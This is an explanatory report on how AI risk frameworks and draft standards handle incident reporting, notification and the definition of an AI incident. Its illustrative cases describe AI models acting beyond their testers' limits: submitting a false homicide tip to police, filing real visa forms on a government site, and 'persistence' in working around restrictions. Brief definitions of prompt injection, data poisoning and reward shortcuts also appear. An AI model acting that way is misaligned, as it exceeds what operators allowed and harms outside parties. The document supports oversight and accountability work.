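# Incident reporting and harm documentation in AI risk management frameworks

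## What an AI incident report is for

An AI incident report describes an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system led to harm or, under some definitions, could have done so. Airlines, hospitals, nuclear plants and drug companies have long filed reports on their own accidents. Safety engineers and regulators read them to learn what goes wrong, how often, and whether anyone should be held accountable. Incident reporting is newer in AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that by July 2025 only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, which includes chatbots and the agents built on them. California and New York were then debating bills that have since become law.

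Most organisations that build or use AI fall outside those mandates. They can instead use AI risk management frameworks, which are guidance documents on how to identify, measure and reduce the risks of AI systems. The frameworks also cover, in varying detail, what to do when a system goes wrong. In the United States, much of this guidance comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards and does not regulate AI companies.

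### One event, from detection to correction

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and perform them. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in the site's tip form and indicated that it might have information about a killing, although it had none.

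Anthropic took about ten weeks to detect the submission, finding it in late September, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). In principle, anyone can notice an incident, including the company's monitoring staff, a user, or the person on the receiving end. The police had the tip in their website's records the whole time, but it was labeled as spam and they had no reason to look for it.

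An incident report also serves as an internal record, which whoever ran the system has to keep. Staff need to save the date, model version, instructions and output while these still exist. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes a detail that only such a record could supply. The testers had forbidden logins, new accounts, purchases, destructive submissions and the entry of personal data, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions." Without the saved instructions, nobody could have told whether the model broke its rules or the rules had a gap. AI failures are hard to trace even with good records. Turri's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) points out that failures depend on the setting in which a system runs, that a data update or retraining can introduce them at many points, and that observers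 often cannot infer the cause from the system's behaviour. Turri therefore suggests keeping a database of AI systems before any incident occurs.

Incident reports are also used to notify those involved. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police found the entry in their tip records and confirmed that it had gone no further. Anthropic also briefed the White House on the cases that involved government agencies, and on 9 October it published an account of this and other unintended actions by its models.

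The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to notify them. Going by the dates, 81 days passed between the tip and the notice, and for most of that time nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip. Once the company found out, it took only a week or two to notify the police. A legal deadline that starts at discovery would have shortened only that last week or two, not the longer period before discovery.

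Anthropic did most of the analysis and correction. It classed most of the behaviours it disclosed as "persistence", meaning that a model unable to complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. The false tip is better explained by the testers forgetting about forms than by persistence. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour, and said it was changing how it trains its models.

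This case is simpler than most because one company did everything. Usually there are two: a developer, which builds the AI system, and a deployer, which puts it to use, such as a bank that runs a vendor's chatbot. The deployer tends to hear about harm first, while the developer is the one able to change the model. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll on faulty products in general. Consumers who had a problem told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency 10% of the time. If AI follows the same pattern, many complaints will stop at the deployer unless something obliges or encourages it to pass them on. Who should do what remains unsettled. After a workshop in May 2026 with more than 400 participants, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users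 among the matters to clarify. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the current federal term for advanced AI.)

It is also debatable whether the false tip was an incident. No detective read it, so under a definition that requires harm it was a near miss, an event that caused no harm but plausibly could have. Had it sent officers to question a neighbour, it would have been an incident under almost any definition. The gap in the instructions, together with the open internet connection, was a vulnerability, which someone could have reported before the model reached the police site. Whether near misses count as incidents makes a large difference to the number of reports, because they greatly outnumber harms. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents hurt nobody.

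### Sharing, reporting and response

People use "incident reporting" loosely for everything an organisation does after a failure. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, has tried to clarify the term. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities, and the Forum presented the same scheme at NIST's May workshop.

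| Activity | Purpose | Timing | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Collective learning and prevention | Continuous | Among companies, researchers and governments |
| Incident reporting | Awareness and oversight | After a qualifying event, within a set period | Usually from a company to an authority |
| Incident response | Containment and repair | As soon as someone identifies the incident | Varies with the case |

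In these terms, switching off internet access was response, the White House briefing comes closest to reporting, and the public account is a form of sharing. Telling the police is harder to classify. The Forum counts affected parties among those involved in response, whereas the federal government puts them under reporting. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST, NSA and CISA issued a week after Anthropic's disclosure, has a final stage called "Report" with three parts: coordinate with affected parties, notify government, and share information publicly. Readers who use both documents have to check which meaning of "report" applies.

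The Forum's reasons for keeping the activities apart are practical. If a remark at an industry meeting can trigger a legal duty to report, companies will say less at those meetings. If companies must finish analyzing an incident's causes by the reporting deadline, their reports will be unreliable. A law requiring companies to file reports does not by itself give the receiving agency staff who can act on them.

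These are sensible points, though they come from companies that reporting laws bind. The Forum wants narrow, precise triggers for mandatory reports and would leave most near misses to voluntary channels. Wei and Heim, who studied nine safety-critical American industries, found evidence that partly supports this. Near-miss schemes do tend to be voluntary, and too low a threshold can overwhelm the people who read the reports. Precise rules spare companies pointless paperwork, but they also make it harder for companies to justify withholding information. Wei and Heim describe how, when the rules on which defect documents to hand over were unclear, car manufacturers denied to the US road safety regulator that defects existed or had anything to do with safety. One of them later recalled vehicles over the faults the regulator had identified.

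### Frameworks, standards and laws

A voluntary framework is guidance that an organisation may follow in whole, in part or not at all. For example, NIST, NSA and CISA call their *Key Practices* voluntary throughout. They address the practices mainly to organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but say they may also apply to deployers.

A certifiable standard is a set of requirements precise enough for an outside auditor to check. The best-known one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. Adopting it is voluntary, but a company must pass an audit to be certified. A law, by contrast, binds everyone it covers and usually carries penalties. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires providers of certain systems to report serious incidents to national authorities.

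Voluntary documents can still become binding, most simply through a contract. A hospital buying a diagnostic model can demand an ISO certificate or copy a framework's advice on notification into the purchase agreement. A supplier that then does not report a failure is in breach. There is a precedent in cybersecurity, where the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) includes supply-chain incident reporting in the baseline goals it recommends to companies.

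Governments can do the same on a larger scale through their purchasing. Wei and Heim note that White House memoranda from 2024 required federal contractors to report "serious AI incidents" to the agencies they served. But a reporting duty based on purchasing policy can end when the policy changes, and the next administration replaced those memoranda in April 2025.

Legislators can write a framework into a statute. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in effect since January 2026, gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's risk management profile for generative AI or a comparable framework. Compliance remains optional in Texas, but a company that forgoes it cannot use this defence.

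Political pressure is less formal but may be as effective. Hoefer reports that in October 2026 a White House task force said AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The federal practices that followed within days were voluntary. Such a statement carries no penalty by itself, but a company that hopes to sell to the government would be unwise to ignore it.

### Five uses, five sets of facts

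What a report should include depends on who will use it. Another laboratory running a similar web test in July would have wanted a warning within days that a model was submitting live forms, along with the type of task and the missing instruction. It could have acted on that warning without knowing the name of the police department, and long before anyone had established the cause.

To find the tip and keep it away from detectives, the police needed to know the date, the page and the text, not how Anthropic trains its models. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that the federal guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance does recommend coordination with affected parties, and NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to open channels for third parties to report incidents to them. Parnes still has a point, because these practices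 are voluntary and don't entitle a victim to a response from the company.

An enforcement agency asks who knew what and when, and which rule applied, so it needs names and evidence that can withstand a challenge. Reporting for this purpose can change behaviour. Wei and Heim cite a study of American data breaches which found that identity-theft complaints from consumers fell by an average of 10.1% where companies had to notify the state's attorney general, possibly because the prospect of a report deterred careless practice.

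For statistics, a thousand reports with the same few fields, completed consistently, are more useful than ten excellent narratives. Statisticians also need to know how many incidents go unreported. One researcher estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft were reported to the federal reporting systems. Public databases of AI incidents depend largely on volunteers' submissions and cannot support a similar estimate.

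Incident reports written for learning have the most demanding requirements. Engineers who want to prevent a recurrence need the whole sequence of events, the near misses that came before, and a frank account of which safeguards failed. Hoefer expects such records to give evaluators real behaviour to test for, standards bodies some evidence about which precautions work, and insurers a better idea of which controls reduce risk. Hoefer adds that this frankness is just as valuable to a plaintiff or a prosecutor.

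Systems that serve both learning and accountability are rare in Wei and Heim's review, because few people will volunteer their mistakes to an agency that can fine them. The conflict between speed and completeness is easier to resolve. For severe incidents, Wei and Heim suggest reporting in stages, sending a short notice soon after discovery and amending it as the investigation proceeds.

Three questions about practice remain. What should an organisation record under the voluntary frameworks, and whom should it tell? Who already documents AI harm routinely, whether in road transport, medicine, banking, public administration or the AI laboratories? And how much can AI reporting borrow from cybersecurity, which already has working definitions, deadlines and forms? NIST intends to update its cyber incident guidelines as part of its work on AI, which suggests that a good deal will carry over.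 But two NIST staff, Raunak and Cihon (2026), told the May workshop in *AI Incident Management* that the AI system is the target of an attack in a cyber incident, while in many of the events that worry people it causes the harm.

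## What the voluntary frameworks ask organisations to do

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is NIST's general guidance for organisations that build, buy or run AI systems. NIST published it in January 2023, and the agency's web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, describes it as intended for voluntary use. The framework consists mainly of 72 short statements describing the outcomes a well-run organisation achieves, and organisations decide for themselves how to achieve them.

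NIST sorts the outcomes under four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, map the setting in which a system works, measure testing and tracking, and manage what the organisation does about the risks it has found. GOVERN 4.3, for example, is the third outcome in the fourth category under govern. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the chapter that lists the outcomes, states that the actions are not a checklist and that users may choose among the outcomes according to their resources. A companion Playbook suggests optional practical steps for each outcome.

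Five of the 72 outcomes relate most directly to incidents. They would apply, for example, if a bank ran a vendor's chatbot that for two days wrongly told some customers they had missed a mortgage payment.

### Five outcomes in NIST's framework

GOVERN 4.3 calls for practices that enable "AI testing, identification of incidents, and information sharing". Organisations do most of this work before anything goes wrong. NIST's *Govern*, the Playbook chapter on this function, suggests writing policies for testing, handling incidents, documenting the response and deciding what to disclose publicly. It also notes that standard tests often miss bias and drift (the gradual loss of accuracy as real-world conditions diverge from the training data), and suggests trying systems in-house. For example, the bank could have let its staff ask the chatbot about their own mortgages for a month.

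The same entry briefly lists places where an organisation "may consider" sending incident information. Two of them, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, are public collections of AI failures. Another is the CVE list, the non-profit MITRE's catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. The list also includes users and affected communities, but not regulators. The CVE list would not suit the bank's problem well, since nobody attacked the chatbot and there may be no flaw in the code that a patch could fix.

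GOVERN 6.2 deals with failures in third-party data or AI systems, such as the bank's chatbot. NIST suggests having a fallback for vital third-party systems and checking that the incident response plan covers them. For the bank, that means having staff who can take mortgage questions by phone once the chatbot is off, and a plan that includes the vendor. But GOVERN 6.2 covers only third-party systems that the organisation has deemed high-risk, so a bank that rated its chatbot as low-risk could skip these measures and still say that it follows the framework.

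Neither suggestion calls for the bank to warn the vendor. The accompanying questions cover whether suppliers, users and others have a way to report vulnerabilities, risks or biases to the organisation. That leaves a gap, since the deployer is often the only party that could pass a complaint on to the developer.

Under MEASURE 3.3, users and affected communities can report problems and appeal against outcomes, and the organisation uses this feedback when it evaluates the system. This is because, according to NIST's *AI RMF Playbook*, the people who build and run an AI system cannot see many of its effects. The suggested steps are mostly measurements, such as checking how well error reporting works, sorting appeals by type and rate, and finding out how many people use the feedback channels and how many know they exist.

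That last measurement is easy to overlook. Four complaints to the bank in two days could mean that the chatbot misled four people, or that it misled four hundred and most of them could not find the form. The bank could find out by comparing the complaints with the chatbot's logs. A feedback channel also depends on people knowing that an AI system has affected them. The Philadelphia police, for example, could not have complained about a false tip that they had never noticed.

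MANAGE 4.1 covers monitoring after launch, appeals, incident response, recovery and the retirement of systems. The Playbook goes furthest towards outside reporting here. NIST's *Manage*, its chapter on this function, suggests that organisations share information about errors, near misses and attack patterns with incident databases, users and other organisations that run similar systems. The wording is firmer than "may consider". If a bank's chatbot wrongly tells customers they are in arrears, other banks with the same vendor would have the most use for a warning, but the bank may hesitate to tell its competitors.

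MANAGE 4.3 is the most explicit of the five about telling people when something goes wrong. Under it, organisations communicate incidents and errors to "relevant AI actors, including affected communities", and follow and document a process for tracking, responding to and recovering from them. "AI actors" covers everyone with an active role in a system's life, including both the bank and its vendor. The customers count as an affected community.

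For this outcome NIST suggests a database of errors, near misses, incidents and negative impacts. Each entry would give the date of the report, the number of reports, an assessment of impact and severity, and the response. NIST suggests a second database for changes to the system, with the reason for each change and how staff made, tested and deployed it. The two are most useful together. If complaints about missed payments began on a Tuesday and the vendor had updated the model on Monday night, the bank could investigate the update first.

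Small differences between versions of this advice can affect what a company records. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, by the privacy group EPIC, lists errors, incidents and negative impacts for the database but omits near misses, which the current Playbook includes. A company that built its database from EPIC's list would have no place for an event that nearly caused harm.

None of the five outcomes has a deadline. The closest is the suggestion under MANAGE 4.3 to share information "regularly", which an organisation could satisfy with a quarterly bulletin even if customers needed the information the same day.

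Elsewhere in the Playbook, NIST recommends keeping an inventory of AI systems that includes contact details and incident response plans, much like the database Turri wants organisations to keep. When an organisation switches a system off, NIST suggests preserving materials for forensic, regulatory and legal review and then looking for the root cause. For smaller organisations without an elaborate governance programme, NIST presents an incident response plan as a workable way to deal with failures and misuse.

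Organisations still have to turn this guidance into a procedure that staff can follow during an incident. The City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan* is a template for public agencies that combines the AI RMF with NIST's guide to handling computer security incidents. It has five phases: preparation, detection and analysis, containment, eradication and recovery, and post-incident activity. This sequence closely resembles the one in the security guide, since the AI RMF's functions have no fixed order. The plan has no separate phase for notifying people outside the agency.

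### The 2024 profile for generative AI

A profile adapts the framework to one technology or sector. The Generative AI Profile, which NIST published in July 2024 as NIST AI 600-1, covers systems that produce text, images and other content. It has more detail on incidents than the framework does, and incident disclosure is one of the four main themes in its appendix.

The appendix defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system contributes, directly or indirectly, to harm to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The bank's false messages might qualify if they caused serious distress or led someone to pay twice. If every customer had dismissed them, they would have been a near miss. NIST still recommends procedures to record and track near misses, along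 with errors and negative impacts, so an organisation that follows the Profile also records events that don't meet the definition of an incident.

The appendix states, "Formal channels do not currently exist to report and document AI incidents." But elsewhere the Profile advises organisations to report incidents as existing law requires, and gives health data breaches and autonomous vehicle crashes as examples. In 2024 the United States had no general channel for reporting AI incidents, though a few sectors had their own. California has since created a channel for frontier developers.

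For everything else, the Profile refers organisations to public resources. NIST suggests that they assign roles and set procedures for informing other AI actors, and people who may be affected, about incidents through outlets such as the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI incident monitor or the vulnerability catalogues. The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and its monitor is not a regulator either.

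The Profile also suggests what an incident report might contain. NIST advises organisations to settle on a minimum set of items and offers nine as examples:

- system ID
- title
- reporter
- system or source
- "Data Reported", probably a misprint for the date of the report
- date of the incident
- description
- impacts
- stakeholders affected

The bank could fill this in within an hour. The completed report would show which system failed, when, and whom it affected. If the fifth item is a date, the report would also show the delay between the event and the report, which was the most telling fact in the Philadelphia case. The list has no item for severity, cause, the bank's response or the date someone noticed the problem. The system ID might include the model's version, but the list does not require it.

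The Playbook's database includes severity and the response, which are absent from the Profile's nine items, but leaves out the Profile's items on the reporter, the description and the people affected. An organisation that wants to follow both documents has to merge the lists itself, and two organisations will probably merge them differently.

The Profile's most practical advice concerns vendors. NIST recommends that organisations document incidents involving third-party data and systems, decide who owns each part of the response, and rehearse their plans regularly. When reviewing contracts, they should consider a clear assignment of liability and ask the vendor to notify them of serious incidents that arise on its side. They can also ask for agreed response times. With such a contract, the bank would learn from the vendor that other customers had seen invented arrears. The contract advice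 doesn't cover notification from the bank to the vendor, so a careful vendor would add that term itself.

The Profile recommends that organisations assess, after an incident, whether staff followed the response and recovery procedures and whether those procedures worked. The assessment includes the procedures for telling other AI actors and, where applicable, legal and regulatory bodies, so it covers disclosure as well as the technical fix.

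The legal defence in Texas can rest on substantial compliance with the Profile. But the Profile consists of suggestions, many of which apply only to developers or only to deployers, so it sets no minimum against which a court could check compliance. A Texas company would benefit from recording which suggestions it adopted and why it left out the rest.

### What NIST has revised

On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the AI RMF, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. The new name follows the federal switch to "super intelligence", a term also used in the draft report on attacks against AI systems that NIST (2026) released for comment in November. The draft keeps the govern, map, measure and manage functions. Version 1.0 remains the one to follow until NIST completes the revision, after which the agency plans to update the Playbook. Organisations that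 have built forms or contracts around numbers such as MANAGE 4.3 should expect to recheck them.

NIST lists no revision of the Generative AI Profile since its original version of July 2024. The profile predates most of the AI agents now in use, and its suggestions on incidents mainly concern harmful content, data and third-party components. NIST separately addressed agents that act outside their operators' limits in the key practices it issued with NSA and CISA in October 2026.

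A profile for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, is at an earlier stage. In April 2026 NIST released a concept note announcing that the profile will guide operators towards specific risk management practices. The note is only a plan for guidance and adds no incident practices for operators to adopt, so a power company still has to work from the general framework and its own sector's rules.

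### ISO/IEC 42001 and the auditor

To be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, an organisation must meet all the main clauses. An annex lists specific safeguards, called controls, and the organisation may leave one out if it justifies the omission in writing. Four of these controls concern incidents.

The control on reporting concerns calls for a process through which people can raise concerns about the organisation's role with an AI system at any stage of the system's life. According to the standard's guidance, the process is meant for employees and contractors, and should offer confidentiality or anonymity, protection from reprisals, and staff with the power to investigate. An engineer at the bank who noticed in testing that the chatbot made up payment dates would use this process.

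The organisation decides at which stages a system should keep automatic event logs, and these must include the time when the system is in use. The control on external reporting requires the organisation to give outsiders a way to report harmful effects to it, similar to MEASURE 3.3. Despite its name, the control does not cover reporting to a regulator.

Under the standard's provisions on communication of incidents, the organisation needs a documented plan for telling users of the AI system about incidents. According to the guidance, it should find out its obligations, including which events it must communicate, how soon, to which authorities and in what detail. The standard itself does not specify any of this, so the plan repeats whatever the law requires and the organisation decides the rest.

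The corrective action clause is compulsory. When an organisation fails to meet a requirement, which the standard calls a nonconformity, it must deal with the consequences, look for the cause, check whether the same thing could happen elsewhere, act, and review whether the action worked. It must also keep records of these steps. An incident is not automatically a nonconformity. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer even though the bank has followed every procedure, the clause doesn't strictly apply, though a sensible bank would take the same steps.

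An auditor visiting the bank a few months later would ask for evidence more than explanations, most obviously the chatbot's logs for the two days, the communication plan, the messages to customers, the complaints from outside the bank, and the corrective action file with the cause, the remedy and some proof that the remedy worked. The auditor would then compare what the bank did with what it had committed to do. Taking nine days to inform customers would be a finding if the plan set a limit of five, but would pass if the plan allowed thirty and no law was stricter. A certificate is therefore evidence that the bank has a process and follows it, but gives customers little indication of how quickly they will hear of a mistake.

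### The Hiroshima code and Singapore's framework

The G7 governments issued the Hiroshima Process code of conduct in October 2023 for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. Two of its eleven actions concern incidents. One is to monitor systems after release for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse. As part of this, the code encourages developers to keep appropriate documentation of reported incidents and suggests rewarding outsiders who find weaknesses. The other is to work towards sharing information and reporting incidents among developers and with industry, governments, civil society and academia.

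The code includes governments among the recipients, which the AI RMF does not. But it names no ministry or agency, and "work towards" commits a company to very little, since a developer that told one university about one failure could claim to have started.

To give the code some force, the OECD opened a reporting exercise in February 2025. Organisations answer a public questionnaire about how they apply the code, including how they document incidents and share information about them. About twenty took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The questions are about procedures, and organisations answered in their own words. The answers describe how a company organises its response to incidents, but they don't include a count of its incidents or enable readers to check whether the procedure worked. The exercise is separate from the OECD's list of 29 criteria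 for describing an individual incident.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI, which a government agency and the AI Verify Foundation published in May 2024, makes incident reporting one of its nine themes. It starts with vulnerabilities, for which it borrows a practice from software security. Outsiders who find a vulnerability report it to the system's owner, who typically gets 90 days to fix it before it is made public.

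Singapore's framework recommends an internal incident process that allows timely notification and repair. Depending on the effect of the incident and how far AI was involved, organisations could also notify the public and governments. The framework suggests that reports could go to an AI counterpart of the information sharing and analysis centres through which companies in a sector exchange news of cyber threats, and to authorities where the law requires it. It acknowledges that formal reporting needs a definition of a severe incident, but leaves that definition for later and refers to the EU's AI Act as one point of comparison. None of the other frameworks covered here openly treats the missing threshold as a problem to solve.

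### How they compare

| Framework | Outside recipient named | Deadline | Threshold for telling outsiders | Required contents | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF and Playbook (NIST) | Affected communities and other AI actors; the Playbook adds public databases and similar organisations | None | None | None; the Playbook suggests date, number of reports, severity and response | Record and share, in the Playbook |
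| Generative AI Profile (NIST) | Public databases as examples; authorities where law requires | None | None beyond existing law | None; nine items suggested | Record and track |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Users; authorities where law requires | Set by the organisation or by law | Set by the organisation or by law | A communication plan and records of corrective action; no fixed report fields | No separate provision |
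| Hiroshima code | Industry, governments, civil society and academia, in general terms | None | None | None | No separate provision; covers vulnerabilities |
| Singapore's framework | A sharing centre as a model; authorities where law requires | None for incidents; typically 90 days to repair a vulnerability | Severity, still to be defined | None | No separate provision; covers vulnerabilities |

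Of the five documents in the table, only ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements, and they apply only to organisations that want to conform to it. The other four make recommendations. A common summary is that all these documents require an internal process and leave outside notification open, but this overstates the first point for those four, which only recommend an internal process.

Whether the second half of the summary is right depends on what notification means. If it means telling anyone outside the organisation, the summary is wrong, because every framework in the table provides for that in some form, and MANAGE 4.3 includes communication with affected communities in its outcome. If it means incident reporting in the Frontier Model Forum's sense, a formal notice to a designated authority, the summary is right. The five frameworks involve an authority only where some other law requires it,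 and none of them itself designates one, defines a qualifying event or sets a time limit.

The best argument for this openness is that NIST wrote one text for hospitals, banks, city governments and small software firms, and expects each to apply it as its resources and capabilities allow. A deadline that suits a hospital may be unreasonable for a firm whose AI sorts photographs. Regulated sectors often have deadlines already, and a second one in a voluntary document would cause confusion and might put organisations off adopting the framework.

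Documents written for a narrower audience tend to be more specific, which supports this defence. The October 2026 federal practices include notifying government. Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and the code contains deadlines, but it helps a small group of developers meet a legal duty.

The objection to such open guidance is that it produces records nobody can compare. If a second bank used the same chatbot, the first might log every false statement about a payment as an incident and end the year with 300, while the second logged only those that cost a customer money and ended with two. Both would be following the framework. Neither the vendor nor a regulator could tell from these totals whether the first bank had a worse system, more customers or more conscientious staff.

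NIST describes the same problem in the public databases, whose maintainers decide case by case what to track, some of them based on the amount of media coverage. It adds that greater standardisation of incident reporting could improve transparency and risk management, and its critics largely agree.

The variety of readers explains why deadlines and authorities are missing better than it explains why common fields are. A three-person firm and a hospital can both record which system failed, when it failed, when somebody noticed, what happened and whom it affected. NIST could recommend one short list of fields for everybody, instead of two that only partly overlap, and still let each sector decide how soon to report and to whom. To reconcile their totals, the two banks would also have to agree on what counts as an incident.

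## Which events count as an AI incident

Definitions of an AI incident differ mainly on whether someone must be harmed, and on whether the AI system must cause the problem or can also be its target. An event can therefore count under one definition but not another, as happened with a set of visa applications in 2026.

In tests that May and August, an Anthropic model had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. Hoefer writes that when the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. Cross (2026) writes in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that the model may have done this after closing the practice page itself, and that it was not one of Anthropic's frontier (most advanced) models.

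According to a State Department official cited in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), the model filed 20 incomplete applications for non-immigrant visas, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and the official said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic informed the department on 8 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published the next day, does not name the agencies involved and describes the cases as having had "minimal real-world impact".

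### Harm and near harm

The OECD has the most detailed general definition of an AI incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes it alongside several others. The OECD definition covers an event, a circumstance or a series of events, so a slow accumulation of wrong decisions can qualify as well as a crash. The development, use or malfunction of an AI system must lead to harm, directly or indirectly. For example, if a benefits office's AI system wrongly stops a payment and the recipient then misses the rent, the missed rent also counts as harm.

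The harm has to fall under one of four clauses:

- (a) injury or damage to people's health
- (b) disruption of critical infrastructure
- (c) breaches of human rights, or of legal protections for basic freedoms, workers and intellectual property
- (d) damage to the environment, to communities or to property

Under all four definitions, the harm must have happened. The OECD has a separate term, "AI hazard", for events that could plausibly lead to an incident. NIST's Generative AI Profile uses nearly the same definition of an incident as the OECD, so it mentions near misses separately.

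The AI Incident Database covers a broader range of events. It began in 2018 as a spreadsheet of AI failures, and its founders had to choose a name. McGregor (2026) recalls in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* that they settled on "incident" because "accident", "failure" and "malfunction" exclude intentional harm, a vulnerability or hazard isn't an event, and "crash" and "recall" are too specific.

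The database now defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system "is implicated". The words "alleged" and "implicated" lower the standard of proof, which suits volunteers who work largely from press reports and cannot inspect the system. An entry therefore does not prove that the AI was at fault.

ISO/IEC 25870, a planned international standard for the contents of AI incident reports, has the shortest definition. According to Garris's *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, the working draft defines an AI incident as an "event associated with an AI system that results or can result in harm", with a note that this includes near misses. The draft grew out of the OECD's reporting framework, and its drafters want the two to remain compatible. But the OECD framework counts only events that resulted in harm, so an organisation could complete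 a valid ISO report on an event that the OECD would not call an incident.

Taken literally, "can result in harm" is a very low threshold, because almost any wrong answer from a chatbot can harm someone who believes it. The draft does not specify which incidents an organisation should report, or to whom, so whoever adopts it will have to add a threshold. The wording may also change before the standard's target date of October 2027.

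AIAAIC, the other public collection of AI failures that NIST's Playbook mentions, also accepts potential harm but requires the event to become public. The visa applications could not have met that definition until they became public in October, although nothing else about them changed that month.

### The legal definition of a cyber incident

Cybersecurity has had a settled definition of an incident for longer. NIST's SP 800-61r3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), takes its definition from a federal statute, 44 U.S.C. 3552. An event that meets either of the definition's two parts counts as an incident.

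An occurrence is an incident if, without lawful authority, it actually or imminently jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system. Confidentiality means that only the right people can read the information, integrity means that nobody has improperly altered it, and availability means that it is there when people need it. An occurrence also counts if it violates, or imminently threatens to violate, the law, security policies or procedures, or acceptable use policies.

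Neither part requires harm. An intruder who reads a payroll file has caused a cyber incident even if no employee loses money. The word "imminent" includes some near misses, such as an intruder who is stopped by staff just before opening the file, but not more remote ones, such as a weak password that nobody has tried.

| Clause | OECD | AI Incident Database | ISO/IEC 25870 working draft | NIST SP 800-61r3 |
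|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | Event, circumstance or series of events | Event | Event | Occurrence |
| Link to AI | Development, use or malfunction leads to the harm, even indirectly | AI system implicated | Associated with an AI system | None needed |
| Harm | Required | An allegation is enough | Not required | Not required |
| Near misses | Excluded | Included | Included | Included if the danger or violation was imminent |
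| What is at stake | Health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities, environment | People, property, environment | Any harm | Security of information and systems; law and security rules |

### AI as the object and as the subject

At NIST's workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon proposed sorting AI incidents into two categories. One is the AI cybersecurity incident, in which somebody attacks the AI system. The working definition comes from a playbook by CISA's partnership with industry. It applies the statute's test of confidentiality, integrity and availability to the AI system, to other systems it enables or creates, and to the information stored on any of them.

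The examples include model theft, data poisoning (planting misleading material in the training data) and prompt injection (giving a model hostile instructions, often hidden in a web page or document it reads). Raunak and Cihon also list techniques for extracting training data from a finished model, tampering with a supplier's components, and attacks on the cloud servers where a model runs.

In an AI-induced incident, an AI system's development, use or malfunction causes harm other than through a breach of the system's own security. Some examples are misuse, such as a criminal getting a model's help with a biological weapon, or a government's hackers running an operation through several accounts at one AI provider. Others are malfunctions, such as a model stating falsehoods, encouraging a user's delusions, failing while helping to run a power grid, or earning a high score on its task through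 a shortcut that its designers didn't want.

Separating attacks on AI from misuse and malfunction lets NIST cover the attacks in the planned update of its cybersecurity guidelines, because security teams already know how to deal with theft and poisoned files. NIST plans separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction.

An AI cybersecurity incident requires only danger, however, while an AI-induced incident requires harm. A malfunction that hurts nobody and involves no attacker, as with the visa applications, therefore fits neither category. One of the proposal's own examples of misuse, in which someone trains an uncensored model on another model's outputs, has a similar problem because it has not yet harmed anyone.

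NIST kept the division in its November 2026 summary of the workshop and mentioned "unintended actions" alongside misuse and malfunction as a source of harm. "Unintended actions" describes the visa case better, but the description still includes harm.

McGregor further divides the AI-induced category into intentional harm and accidents. One reason, McGregor argues, is that companies readily cooperate on security, while product liability makes accident data harder to collect.

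### Control incidents and control near misses

NIST, NSA and CISA dropped the harm requirement when they defined a control incident in October 2026. A control incident occurs when one or more AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take, and so compromise a policy, control or security measure that the operator imposed to limit the task or keep humans in charge. The limit may be explicit or implicit. The event can occur in development, evaluation or use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

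The test is therefore what the operator allowed, so a careless operator might seem to have fewer incidents by setting fewer limits. The word "implicit" reduces this problem. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic's testers had given no written instruction against submitting forms, but the false homicide tip still crossed a limit that any reasonable person would have assumed.

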